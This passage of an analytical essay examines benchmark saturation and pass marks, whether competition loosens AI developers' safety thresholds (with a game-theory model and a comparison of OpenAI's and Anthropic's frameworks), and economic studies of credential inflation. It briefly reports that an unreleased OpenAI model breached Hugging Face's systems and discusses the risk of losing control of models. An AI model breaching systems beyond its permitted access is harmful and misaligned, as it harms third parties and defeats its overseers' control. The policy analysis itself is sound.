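The paper supports its cost assumption with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average about 15 to 25 percent more per hour there than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

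Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to a biography at Tech Policy Press. The working paper recommends public spending on the kind of expert labor that micro1 supplies, and it has no conflict-of-interest statement. In a companion paper, *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue that demand for such work will never disappear. Ansari is micro1's founder and chief executive.

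These ties don't make the figures wrong, but outsiders can't easily check the figures because the wage study the paper cites is an unpublished manuscript. They also show only what hard tasks paid, not how the cost of a useful question changed as models improved. A study by Akhtar and colleagues offers some independent support, finding that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better.

However, questions that are hard for models don't always require rare expertise. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (Paul, 2026) reports a drop from 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes both tests, humans could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 when it launched.

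### Repairs that need no harder questions

Evaluators can sometimes learn more from the questions they already have. Hofmann and colleagues choose each question to match the model's estimated ability, as some computerized exams do for students, and report that ability instead of the percentage correct. They tested this on six language models at many points during training. With ten questions per benchmark, the correlation between training progress and measured performance was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an earlier way of picking questions. The method can't help once even the hardest question is easy for a model.

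*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares models by how they reach correct answers. The researchers took questions that the best earlier models all got right and collected transcripts, the full records of a model's work, from newer models' correct solutions. An AI judge compared pairs of transcripts, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how able each model would be on harder questions. Across 16 models, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than when they assumed that every new model was as able as the average earlier one, which is all that identical perfect scores allow. Hiding the models' reasoning more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science.

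In mathematics and science, the judge did no better than that simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. It also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. Harder questions may therefore be needed most when developers introduce a new kind of model.

### Ranking the leaders and setting a pass mark

A test that can't rank the best models can still show whether they meet a threshold. Suppose the hospital needs software that sorts at least 95% of messages correctly, and tries two products on 400 typical messages whose urgency its staff already know. One product sorts 396 correctly and the other 398. A difference of two could easily be luck, so the hospital can't say which is better. But a product with a true accuracy of only 95% would get 396 or more right in about one in 80,000 such tests, so the hospital can be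 confident that both are good enough.

Published comparisons often ignore luck. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The survey concludes that saturation makes it harder to infer a real difference in ability from a small difference in scores, but doesn't prove a benchmark invalid.

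Item response theory also supports the distinction between ranking the leading models and applying a pass mark. An evaluator needs questions with difficulty near the leaders' ability to rank them, but needs questions near the ability the job requires to apply a pass mark. The pass-mark questions stay useful however far the leaders move ahead.

Software teams already keep tests that they expect their products to pass. Anthropic's guide distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression evaluations, which should have a pass rate near 100%. Regression evaluations check that an AI agent can still do what it could do before. When an agent does well on a capability evaluation, the team can "graduate" that evaluation into the regression set. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs a separate set of tests for each purpose.

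Educational testers have argued over whether a criterion-referenced test needs any spread in its scores. In *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, Woodson rejected the view that it needs none, because that view judges a test by the statistics of a particular sample. If the hospital tests only good products and they all pass, it can't tell whether the test would catch a bad one. It could find out by testing software it knows is inadequate. If that software also passes, the pass mark doesn't screen out inadequate products.

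A test that works on average can also miss the most important errors. If only ten of the 400 messages are emergencies, a product that recognizes 74% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. The test would need more emergencies, but they wouldn't have to be harder than the ones the hospital sees every day.

Paul describes the opposite failure, in which a test ranks models well but doesn't support a claim about what they can do. A ranking requires only reliability, meaning consistent results, while a claim about ability must also hold beyond the benchmark's own questions. Rankings barely changed when researchers paraphrased questions. They also held between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, although scores fell from 93.9% to 77.8%. The successor test may be harder, so the fall doesn't prove that the earlier scores were inflated, but it does show that a buyer can't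 use the same 90% pass mark for both tests.

### What saturation reveals about validity

Saturation can mean a task is solved, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, but only if the test was valid. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an account in which validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. Broader claims need more evidence. A score on short programming exercises may support the claim that a model can write short functions without supporting the claim that it can maintain a company's software.

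Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* (2026) that a benchmark supports a claim about a system's ability only when someone has validated the benchmark for that system. The same score can mean different things for systems that developers optimized differently. Suppose researchers find that models with high scores on programming exercises also write good software at work. If another developer then trains its model on thousands of similar exercises, the finding may not apply to that model, because it could get the same score with much less general skill.

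Schmon concludes that saturation is evidence about how scores relate to ability, not just a sign that people need harder tests. He illustrates the argument with the benchmarks MMLU (knowledge in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), and HumanEval (programming). He also proposes that benchmark papers include a short "Validity Transfer Report" stating the assumptions behind their claims.

When many models get top scores on a test, they may have mastered the task, or their scores may have stopped reflecting the ability. Evaluators can check by giving the models new problems of the same kind and difficulty. If the scores stay high, someone buying a model for that task doesn't need a harder test. If the scores fall sharply, making the questions harder may not help, because developers can train for the new format as they did for the old one. A harder test is the right repair for measuring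 ability above the old ceiling, as with the hacking test.

### When the job stays the same

Supporters of the credential view can accept all this and still ask why a new test must separate the leaders if the job hasn't changed. If 95% accuracy was enough for the hospital when two products reached it, it should be enough when thirty do. The pass mark still identifies products that are accurate enough for the job, so raising it doesn't repair anything.

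Some thresholds are designed to rise as competing models improve. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades models against a reference system based on the two best-scoring small models with relatively open weights. Its makers expect the reference to improve over time, "raising the overall safety expectation", so a model could later get a worse grade without becoming less safe.

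Part of the reply is that many people who use tests have no fixed job in mind. Researchers want to track progress, and developers want to know whether a new training method works. Even the hospital may have good reason to raise its threshold. A product with 95% accuracy gets one message in twenty wrong, and the hospital might accept that only because nothing better exists. When better products arrive, it can reasonably decide that patients should benefit from them, and a safety body can reason the same way about harmful answers. But the justification is then the harm avoided, which the hospital can weigh against the cost, and it would hold even if only one better product existed.

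Repairs also sometimes make a test easier to pass. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. Someone who only wanted to distinguish the top models would have had little reason to make those repairs, though Anthropic gained from the better score.

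On a fixed scale of difficulty and ability, a buyer can also switch to harder questions without requiring more ability. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues for fixed scales of task demands, calibrated to human performance, because the population of AI models changes too quickly to serve as a reference point. In the formula above with a = 1, a model needs an ability of 4.2 to get 90% on questions of difficulty 2. The same model would get about 55% on questions of difficulty 4. If both sets of questions measure the same ability, a buyer who switches to the harder set only to maintain the test should lower the required score from 90% to 55%. Keeping it at 90% would raise the required ability to 6.2 for the same job.

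## The view that competition loosens safety thresholds

A developer loses time and sales when its model reaches a capability threshold, while a rival that ignores the danger loses neither. On the third view, this is why safety thresholds don't keep getting stricter the way Collins thought degree requirements did. Competition gives developers a reason to loosen the thresholds, either by raising the level of ability at which safeguards apply or by weakening the safeguards themselves.

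OpenAI has described how safety measures can delay its work, use computing power and inconvenience customers. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and another, Astra, showed signs of reaching the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI also warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that safety checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, and it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first.

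Critics conclude that developers will relax their safety requirements when their rivals do. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that a "race to the bottom" was speeding up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models approached it.

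Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends flexibility. The company used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

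A lone developer's safeguards reduce some risks more than others. If two equally capable models can help design a weapon and only one developer blocks such requests, attackers can use the other model, so the safeguards protect almost nobody. The risk of accidents, however, adds up across developers. If two careless developers each have a 2% chance per year of losing control of a model, their combined risk is about 4%, and if one of them is careful instead, that risk falls by half. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for misuse than for accidents.

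### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how two developers that both want safeguards can end up without them. Each developer chooses whether to keep or loosen its safeguards. The numbers represent how well each does overall, with developer A's result first.

| | B keeps safeguards | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A loosens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B keeps its safeguards, developer A gets 4 points by loosening its own and 3 by keeping them. If B loosens, A gets 2 by loosening and 1 by keeping. Loosening therefore always raises A's payoff by one point and lowers B's by two, and the same holds when B loosens. In a single round of this prisoner's dilemma, both developers loosen and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept their safeguards.

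Developers meet again with every new model, so they can make their behavior depend on what the other did before. Suppose each promises to keep its safeguards until the other loosens, and then to loosen for good. Let δ be the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with the current one. Keeping safeguards forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A developer that loosens now gets 4 in this round and 2 in every later one, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping safeguards is at least as good if

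3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat is believable because once one developer has loosened for good, the other would get only 1 by holding out.

The weight δ reflects both a developer's patience and the chance that the race will still be open in the next round. If a developer values next year's results at 90% of this year's but sees only a 50% chance that the race will still be open, δ is 0.45 and the promise fails. A model that could take over AI research might end the race, so the promise may be weakest for the models that most need safeguards.

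Loosening permanently is also a harsh response, because one misunderstanding would end the safeguards forever. If the developers restore safeguards after two rounds of loosening, δ has to be at least 0.62. If they restore them after one round, no δ below 1 is enough, because the later one-point loss only cancels the original gain.

### When a rival can't see the loosening

The promise works only if each developer can tell what the other has done. If a developer can loosen its threshold in secret, its rival never responds, so the developer gets 4 instead of 3 in every round. Both developers can work this out, so both loosen, however much they care about the future.

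Partial visibility makes the promise harder to sustain. If the rival has a chance q of noticing before the next round, loosening once gains one point now and has a chance q of costing one point in every later round. Keeping safeguards is at least as good if

qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

As before, δ must be at least 0.5 if the rival always notices. The minimum rises to 0.67 if the rival notices half the time, and to 0.91 if it notices one time in ten.

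In the table, a developer could detect a competitor's loosening because its own result falls from 3 to 1. But real developers lose sales for many reasons, and weak safeguards may do no visible harm for years. Competitors can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, but they can't easily see how a company monitors its models during training or protects them from theft.

### What the companies have written about competitors

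OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may reduce the safeguards it requires for a type of dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has created or released a system with that type of capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Goldman and Kahn left out these conditions when they described OpenAI as willing to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause doesn't change the level of capability that counts as dangerous, but it can reduce the safeguards required at that level.

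The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival limits how far its safeguards can fall but doesn't prevent them from falling. Suppose protection could be scored, and OpenAI is at 80 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 if it judged that this added little risk. Other developers with the same clause could follow, so the least careful company would roughly determine everyone's level of protection.

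Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework doesn't require a public announcement at that step. These rules may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

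Anthropic's policy has three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up its own development.

| Clause | When it applies | What the company does | Effect on its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
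| OpenAI: careless rival | OpenAI confirms that a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may reduce its own safeguards but stays above the rival | Pulls them down toward the rival's |
| Anthropic: clear lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor is close | It delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Holds them up until the lead is gone |
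| Anthropic: careful competitors | Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | It matches or exceeds their overall level of protection, and delays if necessary | Pulls them up toward competitors' |
| Anthropic: better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | It makes a significant effort to catch up but doesn't necessarily delay | Pulls them up toward the competitor's |

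Anthropic's commitment about careful competitors resembles the promise in the game, but it doesn't apply if even one company is careless. If Anthropic had four competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. If a careless competitor is level with Anthropic, neither commitment to delay applies, although Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

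The two companies also treat missing information differently. If OpenAI can't tell what a rival has done, the clause doesn't apply and its safeguards stay in place. If Anthropic can't tell, its commitments to delay don't apply, and it has to rely on its own judgment. OpenAI's wording protects better against false alarms, but it has a drawback in the terms of the game, because a rival that loosens quietly is unlikely to provoke a response.

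### Marginal risk analysis

A developer can also use marginal risk analysis to bring competitors into its ordinary safety assessment, arguing that its model adds little to the risk from existing ones. This argument can fail even with only two models, because each developer can cite the other's model.

Suppose two developers each have a model that could help terrorists make a weapon. The yearly chance of an attack is zero if neither model is available, 5% if one is, and 5.5% if both are, because terrorists need only one. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds half a percentage point to the risk if the other model is already available. If both developers accept increases of up to one point, both release their models, and the chance of an attack rises to 5.5%. Either model alone would have exceeded that limit by adding five points. The two reported increases total one point,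 so 4.5 points of the risk appear in neither developer's assessment.

Anthropic defines the argument as one about risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a competitor's risk is unavoidable only if the competitor would go ahead whatever Anthropic did. If the competitor is justifying its own model by pointing to Anthropic's, each company is treating the other's risk as fixed when the other might change it. The argument is sounder when the other model has open weights, because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can still restrict it.

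Anthropic imposes extra duties on itself when it uses this argument. If it decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk analysis to go ahead, it must discuss how its competitors compare, how this affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must join the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy in approving the assessment. These duties make the argument easier to challenge, but they don't set a minimum level of protection, as OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival does.

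OpenAI and Anthropic both define some thresholds relative to a fixed point in the past, so a competitor's new release doesn't move them. OpenAI measures a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic compares its model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release can still affect how much protection either company considers sufficient once its own model reaches a threshold.

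### Karnofsky's defense and Mowshowitz's reply

In a February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, led the change and published a defense of it the same day. He mainly argued that a promise made years in advance may turn out to require the wrong thing. Many people understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its most capable models from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought models might become capable enough to trigger that requirement within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without a pause that could last years. He also thought the promise pressured staff to conclude that models hadn't reached the thresholds.

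Karnofsky doesn't accept that the current race is a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. In the game, such a company might get a payoff of 3 if both sides loosen their safeguards and only 2 if both keep them, so a rival's promise to keep its safeguards if the company does the same would have no effect. He thinks a pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't think Anthropic can reliably specify them in advance.

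Karnofsky also doesn't expect that a pause would necessarily alert the public. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped work in such a situation would appear to be raising a false alarm.

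Karnofsky prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. His best example is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. He credits the old policy with getting busy teams across the company to work on this together. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of such goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", along with a risk report every three to six months. He expects little from the clauses about competitors, because Anthropic can't easily find out what safeguards other companies have or how capable their unreleased models are.

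Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of quietly breaking its promise later. But he objects that some people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for the company or support it, and that employees had cited it when critics doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. He argues that the company should lose trust even if the new policy is better, because the fear of losing trust gave the promise its force. Karnofsky treats the angry reaction to such changes as a reason to make fewer firm promises, while Mowshowitz sees that anger as the public's way of enforcing them.

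They disagree more about what Anthropic owes than about what happened. The policy had always allowed revisions, and the old version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards crossed a threshold or was about to. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, an employee who supports the new policy, concedes that the original text and many of his colleagues made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. This supports Mowshowitz's point about reliance. It also weakens Anthropic's new promises, since a conditional promise can influence competitors only if they believe it. Karnofsky answers that companies were never going to pause alone for long, so regulators are better off knowing that they can't rely on voluntary promises.

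Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it used to require. The commitment about a clear lead only partly addresses this objection, because it applies only from the "highly capable" level and Anthropic can set it aside once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### Developers that slowed down anyway

In its simplest form, the critics' view is that developers won't accept a costly delay while their rivals carry on. OpenAI did accept delays in 2026, holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28 and postponing parts of Astra's development and release. But it did so after a breach had already shown the damage weak safeguards could do.

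Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. In November 2026 the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Six weeks is hardly an extended period, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

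Amodei also called for federal rules on pausing AI training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A requirement changes the payoffs in the game. If loosening safeguards always brings a penalty of more than one point, each developer does better by keeping them, whatever the other does. If the regulator catches only half the cases, the penalty has to be more than two points.

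*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. One rise in a share price is weak evidence that investors reward caution, but if they do, the only developer to keep its safeguards may lose less than it does in the game. A delay that investors welcome is also little evidence of whether the company would accept a costly one.

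## What studies of degrees and diplomas show about rising requirements

The view that a pass becomes a mark of rank relies on the history of education, so it matters how well researchers have established that history. Fuller and Raman (2017), in *Dismissed by Degrees*, note that some researchers expect credential inflation to be irreversible, with requirements rising as more people become educated. Economists have tested parts of this theory, mostly on American data, but rarely all of it at once.

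### Whether one group's schooling pushes another's

Requirements can ratchet up only if one group's extra schooling pushes other people to get more. Lang and Kropp (1986), in *Human Capital Versus Sorting*, looked for this effect in US state laws that made children attend school up to a certain age. If school mainly teaches useful skills, such a law should change only the behavior of the students it forces to stay. If school mainly sorts people by ability, abler students should also stay longer to distinguish themselves from those students.

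Spence's hiring example, extended to three kinds of worker, shows how this would work. The workers are worth 1, 2 and 3 to an employer, and each year of school after age 14 costs them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6. School adds nothing to what they produce. The least productive leave at 14 and earn 1. The middle group has to stay for enough years, y, that copying it wouldn't pay:

1 ≥ 2 − y/2, so y ≥ 2.

The middle group leaves at 16 and has 1.5 left after the cost of school. To keep the middle group from copying them, the most productive have to stay until 1.5 ≥ 3 − y/4, where y is years of school after age 14. That takes six years. If a law then raises the minimum leaving age to 15, the least productive have only 0.5 left, so the middle group needs 0.5 ≥ 2 − y/2, or three years. That leaves the middle group with 1.25, and the most productive then need seven years.

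| Worker's value to the employer | Leaving age before the law | After the law, if school only sorts | After the law, if school only teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 21 | 20 |

Lang and Kropp found that attendance laws raised enrollment in age groups that the laws didn't directly affect, as the sorting theory predicts. But states may have passed stricter laws when families were already keeping their children in school longer. A student whom the law keeps in school until 16 may also decide to finish because the end is close. *Would More Compulsory Schooling Help Disadvantaged Youth?* examined more recent laws that raised the leaving age above 16. Many of these laws had exceptions or weak enforcement, and they increased school completion and college attendance only slightly. The laws didn't require college, but some of the students they kept in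 school may have gone on to college because they were now qualified.

Kelly Bedard's *Human Capital versus Signaling Models* (2001) used US data from the late 1960s and early 1970s to test another prediction of the sorting theory, that more students drop out of high school when a university is within easy reach. A nearby university draws away more of the ablest students, so those who stop at a high school diploma are a weaker group on average. Suppose that, of 100 high school graduates, 30 are worth $50,000 a year to employers and 70 are worth $30,000. Employers who can't tell them apart pay the average, $36,000. If 20 of the ablest go to university instead, the average for the remaining 80 falls to $32,500, and some students who would have finished high school for the higher wage drop out. If school only teaches, a nearby university gives nobody a reason to leave high school early. Bedard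 found higher dropout rates where universities were more accessible, although those places may also differ in other ways that affect dropping out.

Both studies support the idea that a qualification's value depends partly on who else has it, but they measure how long people stay in school rather than what employers demand for a given job.

### Degrees in job advertisements

Fuller and Raman measured how often employers asked for degrees in 26 million US job advertisements from 2015, collected by the data company Burning Glass. They focused on occupations where 25% to 75% of advertisements asked for a four-year degree, and compared that share with the share of current workers who had one. For production supervisors, 67% of advertisements asked for a degree, but only 16% of current workers had one. They multiplied the gap in each occupation by the number of people working in it, and estimated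 that 6.2 million jobs were at risk of "degree inflation".

A gap in a single year between the share of advertisements asking for a degree and the share of workers who have one doesn't show that requirements rose. For office supervisors, the occupation with the most jobs at risk (about 527,000), 71% of advertisements asked for a degree in 2010 and 70% in 2015, while the share of supervisors with a degree rose from 31% to 34%. Employers' demands were therefore flat over those five years. They may have risen earlier, but the gap could also exist because current workers include people who started decades ago, when fewer had degrees. The advertisements also leave out many openings, since only an estimated 60% to 70% appeared online.

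It is also hard to establish that the work hasn't changed. Fuller and Raman found that advertisements for office supervisors listed nine of the same ten skills whether or not they asked for a degree. But the advertisements that asked for one offered an average salary of $65,200, compared with $51,100 for the others. Either employers were paying 28% more for a qualification they didn't need, or the better-paid jobs involved responsibilities that a list of skills doesn't capture.

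In a survey of 600 business and personnel managers, most employers reported paying graduates 11% to 30% more than workers without degrees, though many said experienced workers without degrees did as well or nearly as well on measures such as productivity and time to promotion. Two-thirds acknowledged that requiring a degree excluded qualified candidates. These answers suggest that many requirements exceed what the job needs. The survey also found that some jobs had changed. Employers wanted people who could use new technology and write clearly, and they treated a degree as a sign of both. The publication discloses that some of the organizations behind the research had an interest in its conclusions. One of them, Grads of Life, encourages companies to hire young people who are out of school and work.

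Counts of workers with degrees also don't show why degrees became more common. FREOPP's *How Unnecessary College Degree Requirements Hurt the Working Class*, a think-tank paper, reports that the share of registered nurses with at least a four-year degree rose from 46% in 1990 to 73%. Hospitals may have asked for more education than nursing requires, but nursing may also have become more technical, or more nurses may have chosen to go to college.

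### Requirements that follow unemployment

Stronger evidence comes from following requirements as the supply of applicants changes. *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) does this using about 67 million online job advertisements from 2007, 2010 and 2012. The share requiring at least a bachelor's degree rose by more than 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2010, during the Great Recession. Within the same detailed occupation, when a state's unemployment rate was one percentage point higher, the share of jobs requiring a degree tended to rise by 0.6 percentage points and the share requiring four or more years of experience by 0.8 points.

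Unemployment and average requirements could rise together even if no employer changed its rules. For example, a recession might hurt coffee chains that hire anyone more than those that want graduates, leaving a larger share of advertisements that ask for degrees. The economists therefore compared advertisements from the same firm for the same job title, and still found an increase in requirements. They also examined the withdrawal of US troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which brought an extra 200,000 to 300,000 veterans a year into the labor force between 2009 and 2012. The government timed the withdrawal for military and political reasons, not in response to local business conditions. Requirements rose more in the states and occupations that received more veterans.

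Modestino and colleagues estimate that the increase in job seekers accounts for at least 30% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010. The published version, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020), also finds that requirements rose more where more workers became available. It uses a smaller set of 36.2 million advertisements, according to the economist Martin Hart-Landsberg.

Their explanation doesn't depend on weaker candidates imitating stronger ones, as Spence's does. An employer with a vacancy can take a less qualified applicant now or hold out for a better one, and holding out is cheaper when good applicants are plentiful. If an average of u graduates apply per month, arriving at random, the chance that at least one applies in a given month is

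1 − exp(−u).

In one example, a graduate is worth $4,000 more to the employer than another worker, after any difference in pay, and each month of searching costs $2,000. When u is 0.5, the employer has a 39% chance of finding a graduate each month. The search takes 2.5 months on average and costs about $5,100, so the employer does better to hire whoever is available. When u rises to 1.5, the chance is 78%, and the search takes 1.3 months on average and costs about $2,600. The employer then does better to require a degree, even though the work and the extra value of a graduate are the same. Unlike in Spence's model, a larger number of strong candidates changes the threshold here.

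The same calculation implies that employers will drop the requirement when graduates become scarce again. In *Downskilling* (2016), Modestino, Shoag and Ballance tested this with 82.5 million job advertisements from the recovery of 2010 to 2014. For each percentage point that local unemployment fell, the share of jobs requiring a degree fell by 0.27 points. This is less than half the response in the earlier study, though the earlier study compared states and this one used counties.

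They also studied counties where a boom in fracking, a method of extracting gas from shale, created jobs and made workers harder to find. The boom affected industries such as manufacturing, timber and farming mainly through the supply of workers, because they sell much of their output elsewhere and don't use the new drilling technology. Employers in these industries lowered their education and experience requirements, even for the same job title at the same firm.

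This result is hard to reconcile with a strict ratchet. Modestino and colleagues estimate that the improving job market reversed up to 20% of the total rise in requirements that occurred during the recession. They attribute 30% or more of that rise to the supply of job seekers, so at most about two-thirds of the increase caused by plentiful applicants had been reversed by 2014. The rest of the original rise must have other causes, such as new technology and possibly a ratchet.

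Fuller (2022) recounts that many large corporations have also announced they would drop degree requirements in much of their hiring. The rise in requirements had become especially marked after the Great Recession. An announcement is weak evidence about hiring, because a manager can remove the degree requirement from an advertisement and still choose the applicant who has a degree. But it does show that companies can reverse a written requirement when they come to see it as a disadvantage.

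### What the certificate is worth by itself

Credential inflation also assumes that employers pay for the certificate itself and not only for what its holder has learned. Researchers can test this by comparing people with the same skills, only some of whom have the certificate. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, used the exit exams that some American students must pass to receive a diploma. Students who score just above the pass mark have learned about as much as those just below it, but only the first group gets the diploma. If employers valued the diploma itself, students just above the mark should earn noticeably more, but Clark and Martorell found little evidence that they do.

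Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, reached a different result for another certificate. People who left high school early can earn the GED (General Educational Development), an equivalent qualification, by passing five tests. In 1990, pass marks differed between states. Someone with a lowest score of 37 and an average of 46 earned the certificate in states that required a minimum of 35, but not in states that required both a minimum of 40 and an average of 45. Tyler and colleagues compared people with the same scores who earned the certificate in some states but not in others, adjusting for differences between the states' labor markets. The certificate raised annual earnings by 10% to 19% among young white dropouts. It had no statistically significant effect among minority dropouts, which the economists call a puzzle.

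Both results could be right. A student who narrowly fails an exit exam has often spent as many years in school as one who narrowly passes, and an employer can see that without a diploma. An employer knows less about a dropout, and a GED shows at least that the person prepared for and passed nearly eight hours of tests. The GED estimate also applies only to people near the pass mark, who are the least skilled of those with a GED. For someone with much higher scores, the certificate might add little to what an employer could find out in other ways.

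Neither study examines whether a certificate loses value as more people earn it, which is the central claim of credential inflation. The GED might have been a good case to study, because the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who completed high school through an equivalency test rose from 4.2% in 1988 to 9.8% in 1996. Changes to the survey may explain part of that rise. But Tyler and colleagues followed people who took the GED tests in 1990, so their estimate can't show whether the certificate's value later fell.

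### How much of a degree's value is learning

*The effect of human capital on earnings* (Arteaga, 2018) tested whether employers pay graduates for what they learned or only use degrees to sort applicants by ability. In 2006, Universidad de los Andes, Colombia's top university, cut the coursework for its economics degree by 20% and for its business degree by 14%, which shortened both from four and a half years to four. Graduates still received the same degree from the same university, so if employers paid only for the ability it signaled, wages should have stayed the same.

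As Arteaga points out in ProMarket, that prediction holds only if the students were as able as before, and an easier degree might have attracted weaker ones. But the size of the entering class, its average score on the national high school exit exam and the graduation rate didn't change. Wages fell by about 16% in economics and 13% in business. Employers also told Arteaga that graduates were doing worse in recruitment, so companies seem to have noticed the missing skills before hiring. The study covers two subjects at one selective university, and employers may test its graduates more carefully than other applicants.

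How quickly employers learn about the people they hire also matters. Lange and Topel (2006), in *The Social Value of Education and Human Capital*, used data on young American workers to estimate this and found that employers learn how productive workers are fairly soon after they start. They conclude that the signalling effects of schooling are small, because an employer has little reason to keep paying for a degree once it can see how good the worker is. This is less reassuring for people who don't get hired. Fuller and Raman describe automated hiring tools that remove applicants without a degree, including experienced ones, before employers can learn how good they are.

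Economists may never agree on how much of a degree's value comes from learning and how much from signalling. Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, argues that the evidence can rule out education only teaching or only signalling, but provides little information about the mixture. Arteaga's result, for example, refutes pure signalling but is compatible with a large amount of it.

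### When employers raise or drop a requirement

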